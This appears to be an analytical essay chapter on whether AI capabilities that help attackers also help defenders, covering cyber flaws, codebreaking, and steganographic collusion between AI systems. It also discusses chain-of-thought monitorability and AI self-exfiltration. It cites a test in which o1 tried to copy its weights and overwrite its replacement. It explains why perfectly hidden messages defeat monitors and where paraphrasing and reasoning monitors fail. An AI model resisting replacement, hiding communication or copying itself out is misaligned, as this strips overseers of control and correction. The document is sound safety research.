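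People can also copy a method and use it without its inventor. If an AI devised a way to detect hidden aims in other models, researchers could test it by planting aims in small models and checking whether the method finds them. If it did, they would know that it works on those models, whatever the AI's own aims. They still could not infer that it would work on the AI that devised it, which might have chosen a method that fails on systems like itself. Some abilities may not transfer to people at all. Yudkowsky argues, for example, that superintelligent AI systems could coordinate by reasoning about each other's code, which people could not do.

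The reply therefore covers results that people can test independently, such as factors, proofs and reproducible flaws, and methods that they can try on cases where they already know the answer. It also covers technology that people develop themselves and an AI learns to use, since they don't need the AI to provide it. It does not cover an AI's unsupported assurance that a more capable system will treat people well. People cannot test that assurance independently, so they could rely on it only if they already trusted the AI.

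## The view that it depends on timing, access and the task each side faces

A third view is that the shared-technology argument holds for some technologies and fails for others, just as people can check some but not all of what an untrusted AI produces. On this view, people can often predict whether the argument will hold for a future technology by comparing the attacker's position with the defender's.

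### Five differences between attacker and defender

A *capability asymmetry* is a difference between attacker and defender in access to a technology, in timing, or in the difficulty of the task each must do with it. Five kinds matter to this argument.

- *Access* concerns who holds the technology. If only one government can break a cipher, its rivals may not know that they need a new one.
- *Timing* concerns who has the technology first and how long each side needs to put it to use. A thief can use a copied key tonight, but the owner of a large building may need weeks to change every lock.
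- *Task* concerns how much each side has to do. A burglar needs one open window, while the householder has to check them all.
- *Required reliability* concerns the odds each side can accept. A terrorist group may be content with a one-in-ten chance of success, but no airport could accept a scanner that missed one bomb in ten.
- *Trust* concerns whether the defender can believe what the tool reports. A safe-cracker knows a tool works when the safe opens. If an inspection tool finds no weakness, the owner can't tell whether the safe is sound or the tool missed something.

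Access and timing determine whether defenders have the technology early enough. The task defenders face, reliability and trust determine how hard it is to turn the technology into a safeguard. These five factors don't determine whether defenders make the effort, which depends on people and institutions.

If an attacker needs only one success, the defence must be more reliable as the number of attempts grows. Suppose a defence stops 99% of attempts and an attacker can make 100 independent ones. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To reduce that chance to 1%, the defence would have to stop about 99.99% of attempts.

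The same arithmetic can favour the defender. An AI planning a takeover may have to get past every inspection, while the inspectors need to catch it only once. If it has a 99% chance of passing each of 100 independent inspections, it has only a 37% chance of passing them all. It may also want much better odds than a terrorist group would accept, because it could lose everything if people caught it. However, the calculation depends on the inspections being independent, because if they all have the same blind spot, an AI that passes one will pass the rest.

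Developers can also give defenders a head start, because they can test a model before anyone else uses it. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest cybersecurity abilities. Such a lead is temporary. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that, a few days earlier, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies had warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. How much a lead helps defenders also depends on the order in which AI abilities arrive.

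### How the balance changes as both sides invest more

Even if attackers and defenders have equal access, the outcome can depend on how much of the technology they both have. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe examine how an attacker's chance of success changes when both sides increase their investment together. AI could have the same effect as such an increase by making the same kind of work cheaper for everyone.

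Garfinkel and Dafoe modelled ground invasions and cyberattacks. A small army cannot cover a long border, so an invader can concentrate its forces where the line is thin. If both armies grow, the defender can eventually hold the whole border. In the cyberattack model, both sides search for flaws in the same software, and attackers need one that the defenders have not found and fixed. In both models, extra investment favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high, a pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe call "offensive-then-defensive scaling".

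A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability *p*. An attacker can use a flaw only by finding it when the defender does not, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*). The chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))¹⁰

If each side finds only 1% of the flaws on average, the attacker has about a 9% chance of finding one the defender missed. If each finds half of them, the chance rises to 94%. If each finds 99%, it falls back to 9%, because the defender has found nearly everything the attacker could use.

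This supports a version of the shared-technology argument, but only when the technology is very strong. Before it reaches that point, better tools for both sides make the defender less safe.

The good outcome also depends on installing the fixes. If both sides find 99% of the flaws but an organisation has installed only 90% of the available fixes, the attacker's chance of having a usable flaw there rises from 9% to about 68%. Better bug-finding would then hardly help the organisation, which needs to install fixes faster.

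AI has already made large searches for software flaws affordable. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes a system that finds flaws in Linux, confirms them and writes repairs. In one run it did this for 948 flaws that could let someone with limited access to a computer gain greater control of it. The run cost $1.2 million, or roughly $1,270 per flaw. An attacker could pay for a similar search and would need only one unrepaired flaw. OpenAI also found that stronger models discover more vulnerabilities, so a single search does not find them all.

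In Garfinkel and Dafoe's two models, the defender gains at high investment because a border has a fixed length in one and a program has a limited number of flaws in the other. The models therefore don't establish a general law. Formal verification might rule out whole classes of flaw, but nobody has a comparable list of the ways an AI's goals could be wrong.

### Building the protection first

If defences do not arrive automatically with the threat, people can try to build them earlier. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed this in *Existential Risks* (2002) under the name "differential technological development". He thought it was probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but he thought people could influence how quickly and in what order technologies developed. He proposed slowing down the dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against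 them, for example by developing vaccines and sensors while delaying biological weapons.

Vitalik Buterin built a broader programme on a similar idea in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). He calls it "d/acc", where "acc" is short for "acceleration" and the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. Buterin wants people to favour technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack, such as better air filtration, more secure software and tools for checking information.

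In *d/acc: One Year Later* (January 2025), Buterin added measures for the possibility that these defences would not be ready in time. The milder one is legal liability for harm done with AI. If that is not enough, he wants governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. He suggests building AI chips that need regular signatures from several international bodies to keep running. Including this emergency measure suggests he was not confident that defensive technology would keep up with the danger.

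The proposal has an older parallel in the debate over nanotechnology. K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) describes molecular machines that can build almost anything, including copies of themselves. He warned that a tough, self-copying machine might outcompete natural bacteria and reduce the living world to dust within days. As a defence, he proposed "active shields", large populations of machines that would find and destroy dangerous replicators much as white blood cells attack germs. The same advances in molecular manufacturing would make both the replicators and the shields possible.

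Drexler argued that the shields had to be developed before the replicators, so responsible groups would need to lead the research and keep early experiments in sealed laboratories. Bostrom was more pessimistic. He argued in the 2002 paper that destructive nanomachines would be much easier to make than an effective global shield, so there would probably be a period when the weapon existed but the defence did not.

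Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, argued in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000) that the shield would itself be dangerous, because nothing could prevent it from developing something like an autoimmune disease and attacking the living things it was supposed to protect. The shield would need to be more reliable than a replicator, because it would have to tell friend from enemy almost perfectly all over the world, while a replicator's maker might not care what else it destroyed. Joy concluded that people should give up the most dangerous lines of research.

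Robert Freitas was more hopeful about detection. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators* (2000), he calculated that replicators consuming the living world would need about 20 months to finish if they kept their heat near the limit of what climate scientists would immediately notice. Faster replicators would run hotter and be easier to find. Defenders would therefore have time to respond, provided that they were watching and had something effective to deploy.

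The threat also changed. Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004) that factories built with nanotechnology would not need free-roaming, self-copying machines. People could therefore avoid a runaway accident, and the greater worry was that someone would deliberately make weapons. The chemist Richard Smalley denied that Drexler's molecular assemblers could work. If he was right, neither the threat nor the shield was possible. Nobody has built either, so whether a shield would arrive in time remains untested.

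### Codebreaking in December 2026

Much of the cryptography that protects internet traffic depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. Finding a shortcut would let an attacker break the protection, or let a defender identify which systems to replace.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of this cryptography while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They had promptly told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

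As far as the public knows, defenders had the capability first. Outsiders can't tell how long their lead is, or whether they have one. The companies warned that American labs are not the only research labs. An intelligence agency that had found the same weaknesses earlier would have good reason to keep them secret.

The protection took years, but most of that time had already passed. The US standards agency NIST began looking for replacements in 2016 because future quantum computers might break the older systems, and it published its first finished standards in 2024. These "post-quantum" standards rest on different mathematics, and the two companies say the new weaknesses do not affect them. The new standards still have to be installed. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch in several years but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems. Other organisations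 may take much longer, since in 2024 NIST was proposing to phase out the older algorithms by 2035.

This is a success for defenders, but it supports the shared-technology argument less than it seems to, because AI revealed the danger while the replacement came from years of work on a different danger. If AI had found the same weaknesses in 2015, defenders would have known what was broken but had no finished standard to move to. AI might have helped them design one, but cryptographers trust a new system only after many people have tried and failed to break it.

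In July, the cryptographer Matthew Green welcomed the timing of two attacks that Anthropic had just published, both found with its Mythos Preview model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and the other improved on known attacks against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither affected any system in use. Green says there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at codebreaking, because people are still choosing the new algorithms and can discard weak candidates (quoted in Willison, 2026).

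Green notes a possible exception, in which AI undermines all the hard problems cryptographers rely on or the world turns out to be "Minicrypt". This is the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo's name for a hypothetical world in which some encryption works but public-key cryptography does not. Public-key cryptography lets two strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret. If no version of it can be secure, defenders cannot build a replacement, however early they learn of the problem.

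Codebreaking also illustrates the trust asymmetry. In Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), Green points out that a complete attack is very easy to check, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. A subtle improvement, such as the one against AES, is harder to check. A machine-checked proof can help, but human experts may still have to confirm that it proves the right theorem. A claim that a system is secure is even harder to check, since no single demonstration can establish that every attack will fail.

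Outsiders can't check the December findings because the companies haven't named the affected algorithms. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes two US notices from 2 December. In one, three federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the National Security Agency, writing alone, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Both could be true if the flaws are serious but would take time or unusual resources to exploit.

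No attack using the weaknesses was publicly known as of 6 December. That day, Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the joint statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic collapse was imminent. But if the weaknesses allow decryption, an attacker who has recorded old traffic could still read it after everyone has moved to the new standards.

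### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of websites, had no replacement ready. In October 2026 they released emergency fixes for two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a server. In the more serious one, a request that reached PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment could leave half-prepared data in memory, which PHP could later treat as valid.

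Defenders saw the first signs of this problem in 2024, without AI. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that a developer came across it while fixing another issue from an outside audit. Nobody knew a practical way to exploit it then. The security team considered several repairs, but each risked breaking existing software, creating a new way to crash servers or forcing changes on many outside developers. The team worked by consensus and could not agree, so work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay a "structural failure".

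The security firm Calif began an audit on 30 July 2026 and reported a working attack on 11 August. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, Calif used the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model. OpenAI and the security firm Wiz independently reported the same underlying flaw, OpenAI also on 11 August and Wiz on 24 August. Three groups had reported one old flaw within two weeks, and attackers with similar tools could plausibly have found it too.

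The repair became the Foundation's top security priority on 11 August, and the fixes came out 71 days later, on 21 October. Meanwhile, the maintainers and their partners prepared large web hosts before the public learned of the flaws. This arrangement lasted until 20 October, when the flaws' identification numbers began circulating online, two days before the planned release.

Some attackers may not have needed the leak. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. The security company OffSeq recorded a suspicious request on its decoy servers about seven hours after the leak and 16 hours before the fix (*PHP2Shell in the wild*, 2026). The decoys could not show whether an attack would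 have worked.

The most visible harm was disruption, as website operators around the world took their services offline on 21 October. Popular AI (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, stresses that they did this as a precaution and that it does not mean anyone had hacked them. The mass break-ins many people expected did not follow in October. Adrian Sanabria, a security analyst, had seen no evidence of breaches by late that month, and the publicly available attack programs did not seem to work. Calif and another firm, Trail of Bits, reportedly had working ones and kept them private. But on 28 October Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network linked to the US government.

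Whittaker credits the coordinated preparation and luck, since the flaws were unusually difficult to exploit. Defenders cannot count on similar luck next time. Many servers also remained exposed. The flaws go back to PHP 5.4, but OffSeq lists fixes only for version 7.4 and later, so owners of older systems would have to upgrade before they could apply them.

AI made the maintainers better at finding flaws but also increased their workload. Between 1 July and mid-October, the security team published 15 confirmed vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI helps to sort the reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every repair. An attacker can discard a hundred ideas that fail and keep the one that works, while the maintainers have to examine every report because any one might be real.

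The October repair was also incomplete. On 19 November PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, and Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that one came from a gap in the PHP2Shell fix. Four days later Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, described another flaw that reopened the same route into servers.

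## Whether the ability to hide messages brings the ability to find them

Attackers and maintainers of PHP were looking for the same flaws, so better tools for finding them could help both, but hiding a message and finding one are different tasks. *Steganography* means hiding a message inside another that looks ordinary, and one worry is that AI systems could use it to plan together even while people read everything they write. The shared-technology reply is that if models could hide meaning in ordinary text, similar models could find it. Here T is the skill of shaping text finely enough to carry a second meaning, and S is a reliable detector.

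### The prisoners and the warden

The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons set out the standard version of the problem in 1983. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape, but they can exchange letters only through the warden, who reads every one and will act at the first sign of a secret message. An encrypted letter would give them away even if the warden could not read it, so their letters have to look innocent.

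Simmons had a real case in mind. Anderson explains in *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* that the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities to check compliance with arms treaties. A sensor would be allowed to report how many missiles a site held, but not where they were. Each side therefore had to work out whether the other's sensors could hide forbidden information in the permitted reports.

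A *passive* warden only reads the letters and decides whether to raise the alarm, while an *active* warden may also change them before delivery. American postal censors did this during the Second World War, deleting the X's lovers put in their letters and moving the hands of watches sent by post. One censor changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased". The reply was, "is father dead or deceased?" The change had disrupted a possible signal, and the reply suggested that the exact word mattered.

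If two AI systems exchange messages through a company's servers, the company can act as a passive warden, inspecting the messages for hidden meaning, or as an active warden, altering them to disrupt it. People who say that similar models could find the hidden meaning assume that a passive warden will succeed.

### How much a reader must miss

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, developed a result first presented in 1998 that limits how well any passive warden can do. The warden sees a letter and has to choose between two explanations, that it is ordinary or that it carries a hidden message. Let P(x) be the probability that an ordinary letter reads exactly x, and Q(x) the probability that a message-carrying letter does. The *relative entropy* between the two kinds of letter is

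D = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

The logarithm measures, in bits, how strongly a letter is evidence of innocence, and the sum averages this over all ordinary letters. D is zero only when the two kinds of letter have the same probabilities. A method of hiding is ε-secure if D is at most ε, so a smaller ε means better hiding.

Suppose prisoners mention the weather in half of their ordinary letters and in 68% of those that carry a hidden message, and the letters are otherwise alike. The relative entropy between the two kinds of letter is then about 0.1 bits.

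Cachin proves that a warden who must never raise a false alarm misses at least a fraction 2^(−ε) of the hidden messages. With ε = 0.1, that is at least 93%, and by Cachin's more general inequality, even a warden who wrongly flags 1% of ordinary letters misses at least 90%. A real detector may miss more. In the weather example, a warden who never raises a false alarm catches nobody, because innocent prisoners write about the weather too.

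The warden does much better with more letters. If the prisoners send 100 independent letters, each with ε = 0.1, the total is 10 bits and the bound falls to 2^(−10), or about 0.1%. In the example, the warden could count the letters that mention the weather. Innocent prisoners would mention it in about 50 letters out of 100 and plotters in about 68. A warden who accused anyone with 60 or more such letters would wrongly accuse about 3% of innocent prisoners and miss about 4% of plotters.

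AI systems write a lot of text, so this could give defenders an advantage. But the prisoners can respond by hiding less in each letter. If they cut ε to 0.001, the total over 100 letters is only 0.1 bits, and a warden who raises no false alarms again has at least a 93% chance of missing the hidden messages.

At ε = 0 the two kinds of letter are statistically identical, so no detector, however intelligent, can beat guessing, no matter how many letters it reads. A warden could be as good as the prisoners at hiding messages, or better, and still be unable to find theirs. This is a counterexample to the step from T to S.

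It is less clear whether anyone can reach ε = 0 with real prose. Cachin points out that a perfectly encrypted message looks just like random bits and so can hide among them, but no warden would let prisoners send random bits. The result is only as reliable as the mathematical description of ordinary letters. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) proves that perfect hiding is possible in simplified text, where each symbol depends on only a limited stretch of what came before. Such text can carry almost as much hidden information as its unpredictability allows. Human prose is more complicated, and nobody knows its exact probabilities.

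An AI system may be better able than a human prisoner to hide messages. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, which in principle gives an exact description of the system's ordinary writing. A developer with the same model would have the same description, but it would not help them find a hidden message if the text carrying it had the same probabilities as ordinary writing.

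The shared-technology argument has some force while models of ordinary text are imperfect. Anderson observes that the warden needs a good model of ordinary text to succeed, and that the prisoners are in danger if the warden's model is better than theirs. Defenders with stronger language models than the hiders might therefore catch them. This advantage has a limit, however. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models of invasion and hacking, heavy investment by both sides eventually favours the defender. Anderson's argument implies that with hidden messages it would eventually favour the hider, since the warden can detect them only because nobody has a perfect model of ordinary text, which would make hiding them trivial.

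### What a shared secret gives the hiders

If a hidden message looks ordinary to the warden, the recipient needs a way to read it that the warden lacks. Cryptographers usually assume that the warden knows the prisoners' general method, so the recipient must instead have a *key*, a secret the prisoners agreed on before their arrest.

The key determines which of a great many possible readings of a letter is the intended one. A warden with unlimited computing power could try every key, but would also find plausible readings in innocent letters. If innocent letters yield as many of these as guilty ones, the warden has no grounds for accusing anyone. Of the five asymmetries between attacker and defender, this is one of access, but the warden lacks the key, which no improvement in the shared technology supplies.

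The prisoners may not need to meet first, because Anderson showed that they can use public-key cryptography instead. This is less convenient, since every possible recipient has to try to decrypt every message. It also relies on a cipher that the warden cannot break, so AI that is good at codebreaking could help the warden. According to *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems*, a message can go undetected without a secret key if the hidden content already looks like random noise. But without a key, a warden who knows the method can extract that content as easily as the recipient can, so only its resemblance to noise protects it.

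Whether a developer can find messages hidden between AI systems depends partly on how the systems came to share a secret. If the developer records everything two systems exchange from the start, it may see them agree on one. Two copies of the same model might instead share a private convention because they have the same weights. The developer has those weights too, but would need good interpretability tools to find the convention in them. It could also show a suspicious message to a third copy and see how it reacts, which a prison warden cannot do with a prisoner. A strange reaction would be a useful warning, but a normal one could mean either that the copy found nothing or that it recognised a test.

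### Destroying a message without finding it

An active warden can block hidden messages without having to detect them, which Cachin's bound shows can be very hard. The warden rewrites every letter in new words, destroying any message that depended on the original wording. Capable language models are good at rewriting, so the technology that makes hiding possible also gives defenders this safeguard. A company could have a separate model paraphrase everything that two AI systems send each other.

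Anderson gives two conditions under which an active warden can block hidden messages completely. The warden must understand the communication at least as well as the prisoners do. The hidden information must also be cleanly separable from the open information, so that the warden can replace it with noise and leave the rest intact. Where the two are intertwined, the warden may only be able to reduce how much hidden information gets through.

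Both conditions are hard to meet with AI. The first suggests that the rewriting model should be as capable as the systems whose messages it rewrites. But people may have least reason to trust the most capable models, and a rewriter that shared those systems' aims could let their hidden messages through. An older, weaker model is easier to trust, but it may leave in place some detail that a stronger model can use to carry a message. Whether the second condition holds depends on the text. A faithful paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the meaning, so a signal in the content itself would survive.

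The warden can remove more hidden information by rewriting more freely, but the message then loses more of its meaning. Changing the adjectives in a friendly letter does little harm, while similar changes to a contract, a proof or a computer program may ruin it. If the warden cuts a long technical message down to one sentence, little room remains for a secret, but the recipient may also lose information they need for their work.

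How much hidden information the warden has to remove depends on the plot. Sending a large stolen file takes millions of bits, while agreeing to act on a certain day takes very few. A rewriter that lets through only a few hidden bits would stop the file transfer but might not stop the agreement. AI systems that can predict each other well enough may not need to send a message at all.

Rewriting does make hiding messages harder in another way. Anderson's simple public-key method fails against an active warden, who can alter messages, and Anderson leaves open whether any version could withstand a warden who can add only a limited amount of noise. Hiders whose messages are rewritten may therefore still need to agree on a secret in advance.

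This preserves a weaker version of the shared-technology argument. Defenders can use skill with language to disrupt hidden messages in the channels they control, which makes this kind of plot less likely to succeed, but they learn nothing about the systems' goals this way. If a detector caught two AI systems plotting, people would have a reason to retrain them or shut them down. Rewriting the messages only makes it harder for the systems to communicate, so both stay in use and nobody knows they are plotting.

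### Whether written reasoning shows what a model computes

Developers also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. This *chain of thought* works rather like a message from the model to itself. Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, say it offers a unique opportunity for safety, because people can look for an intention to misbehave before the model acts on it. They also warn that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and that the opportunity may be fragile.

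A reader of this text can miss part of what the model computed, either because the text carries a second meaning, as in the prisoners' letters, or because it leaves that part out. Roger and Greenblatt have shown that models can encode reasoning in text in a form that people cannot interpret. Most of the 2025 and 2026 measurements concern omission, which skill at finding hidden messages would not fix.

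In the usual experiment, researchers add a hint to a question and check whether models that follow the hint mention it in their reasoning. When Chen and colleagues did this with multiple-choice questions in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a larger version on 12 models with public weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, and then again with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. One hint gave the opinion of a Stanford professor, and another was presented as coming from a stolen answer key. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Another AI model judged that their reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Model size explained little of the difference.

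DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this experiment, almost twice its 2025 figure. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The choice of judge matters a great deal. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A search for telltale phrases gave 74.4%. Adding a panel of three AI models to judge the unclear cases raised this to 82.6%, while the single, stricter judge gave the 69.7% reported above. The two methods that use AI judges even disagree about which hints models tend to leave out:

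| What the hint appealed to | Acknowledged, single judge | Acknowledged, phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer in the question's data tags | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

A developer therefore can't use any single percentage to decide how far to trust written reasoning. Still, about one case in six is unacknowledged even by the most generous method.

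The omissions may be less alarming than the totals suggest. By the single judge's count, models acknowledged hints involving rule-breaking most often. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A safety monitor needs to catch wrongdoing, but it doesn't need a full account of every influence. However, researchers planted these hints, and a model with a harmful aim of its own might behave differently.

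People who see only a model's final answer learn much less than those who can read its reasoning. A keyword search of Young's results found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. This gap is weak evidence of concealment, because a short answer need not repeat everything that led to it. But outsiders do need access to the reasoning to check a model this way.

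Copying a hinted answer takes almost no reasoning, so the model has little need to write anything about it. Its written reasoning may be a better record of how it does harder tasks. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. Otherwise it can be "performative", as when a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a test in which researchers put errors into a model's reasoning and check whether the rest of its text follows them. How much the written steps matter depends on the difficulty of the task.

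This gives defenders some reassurance. A complicated plot would presumably take a lot of reasoning, and a model that could not do that reasoning silently would have to write it where people could read it. The more a model can do without writing anything down, the weaker this reassurance is.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, measured how well OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solves competition mathematics problems without written reasoning. Astra could solve about half of the problems rated at 30.9 minutes of work, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached that success rate only on problems rated at 3.6 minutes. OpenAI reports the results in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and warns that the model may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure. Solving a mathematics problem is also very different from planning a takeover, but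 the more than eightfold increase leaves less of the reasoning for people to read.

OpenAI also tested how informative Astra's reasoning was when nothing encouraged the model to hide it. A second model answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced it, how it had solved a problem, or whether it had cheated on a coding task. This second model saw Astra's reasoning, Astra's actions, or both. Access to the reasoning helped considerably, but Astra's reasoning was less informative than Sol's, mostly because Astra wrote less of it and sometimes none.

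When OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, most of the gap closed. It remained on two sets of tasks because a change the testers had made shifted Astra's answers, while Astra's reasoning gave a justification that looked independent of the change. Astra's actions were easier to interpret than Sol's, but the reader still generally did worse with Astra when given both reasoning and actions.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, although the model can sometimes evade monitors when told to. A failed search alone would be weak evidence that nothing is hidden, since by Cachin's result the best-hidden messages can't be detected.

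The shared-technology argument implies that people should get better at reading models as the models improve. For written reasoning, the recent trend is in the other direction. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better text prediction, a language model's basic skill, to better reasoning without written steps. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can also increase its control over what it writes. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as systems become more intelligent. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening in UK AISI's tests, some faster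 than the institute had anticipated.

Developers may be able to reverse part of this. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker, Anwar and colleagues (2026) describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made less informative, and monitoring improved in all three. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not been degraded. However, reasoning can predict an answer very well and still leave out what prompted it. A model that follows a professor's hint and then writes a convincing argument for the same answer, without mentioning the hint, would score well on this measure.

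## Whether a model that could copy itself out could also secure the system

The shared-technology argument should be stronger for *self-exfiltration*, in which a model copies its own weights to computers its developer does not control, than for hidden messages. Breaking out of a computer system and securing it both begin with a search for weaknesses, whereas hiding a message and finding one take different skills. Here T is the skill of finding and using weaknesses in the developer's systems, and S is a system with no weakness that the model could use.

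The argument has two versions. In the first, a model able to break out could find the weaknesses it would exploit before it did so, and its developer would fix them. In the second, a model that skilled could also do alignment research that would keep later models from trying to leave. The second version depends on whether people can safely use a very capable AI for that research. The first is a claim about computer security, and evidence from 2026 bears directly on it.

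### Leike's account and what has changed

In September 2023 Jan Leike, who then worked at OpenAI, published *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* on the blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. He argued that the key question about misalignment risk is whether a model can steal its own weights. A developer that controls a model can shut it down, restrict access to it, move it or delete it, and so can limit further harm after noticing a problem. The developer probably can't undo an escape, because copies are easy to make and hard to track down.

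According to Leike, the model could get out by persuading an employee to take the weights, tricking one into doing so, or exploiting flaws in the software that runs it. The first version of the argument addresses only the software flaws. A model's skill at persuasion does not make staff harder to persuade, although the developer can let fewer of them handle the weights.

Leike thought security alone was not enough. Tighter security raises the skill a model needs to escape, so a model that still escapes will be more capable and could do more harm. He concluded that any model able to escape must be aligned well enough not to seriously try, and that developers bear the burden of proving it is.

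In 2023 Leike described the best models as "pretty bad" at dangerous tasks of this kind. In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests the separate skills a model would need to copy itself and keep running. None of the five models it tested posed a credible threat of self-replication. They could copy weights out of systems with simple protections, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. That December the institute reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, though it still thought a real-world attempt was unlikely to succeed.

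These tests measure ability, not willingness. In a 2024 test of OpenAI's o1, the model found memos saying that it was misaligned and that a new model would replace it. In 2% of cases it tried to copy its supposed weights and overwrite the new model, according to the system card that Willison quotes.

The software route has changed most since then. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models tried to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Nobody had trained it specifically for this. The skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which also made the model better at repairing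 flaws.

### The developer's head start

Self-exfiltration is in some ways the most favourable case for the shared-technology argument. The developer has the model before anyone else does, owns the systems that need protecting, and can order repairs instead of having to persuade volunteers to install them.

Anthropic's models also became good at finding and fixing vulnerabilities before they became good at exploiting them, which helped defenders. In March 2026 Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, and that every one was real. But defenders had this advantage only briefly, since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April.

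Fixing vulnerabilities takes much longer than finding them, as PHP's maintainers also learned. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. In June, a critical brief by flyingpenguin (2026) counted 23,019 reported vulnerabilities, of which a human or a security firm had verified 1,752. The brief found published fixes for 75. Some of the rest may have been minor or mistaken, and others may have had unannounced fixes. An AI developer could fix its own code faster, but its servers also run operating systems and libraries that other people maintain.

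### One way out against full coverage

Suppose a system has *n* possible weaknesses. Defenders leave each one open with probability *q*, and an attacker finds any open one with probability *r*. If the weaknesses are independent of each other, the chance that the attacker finds at least one is

P(breach) = 1 − (1 − *qr*)ⁿ

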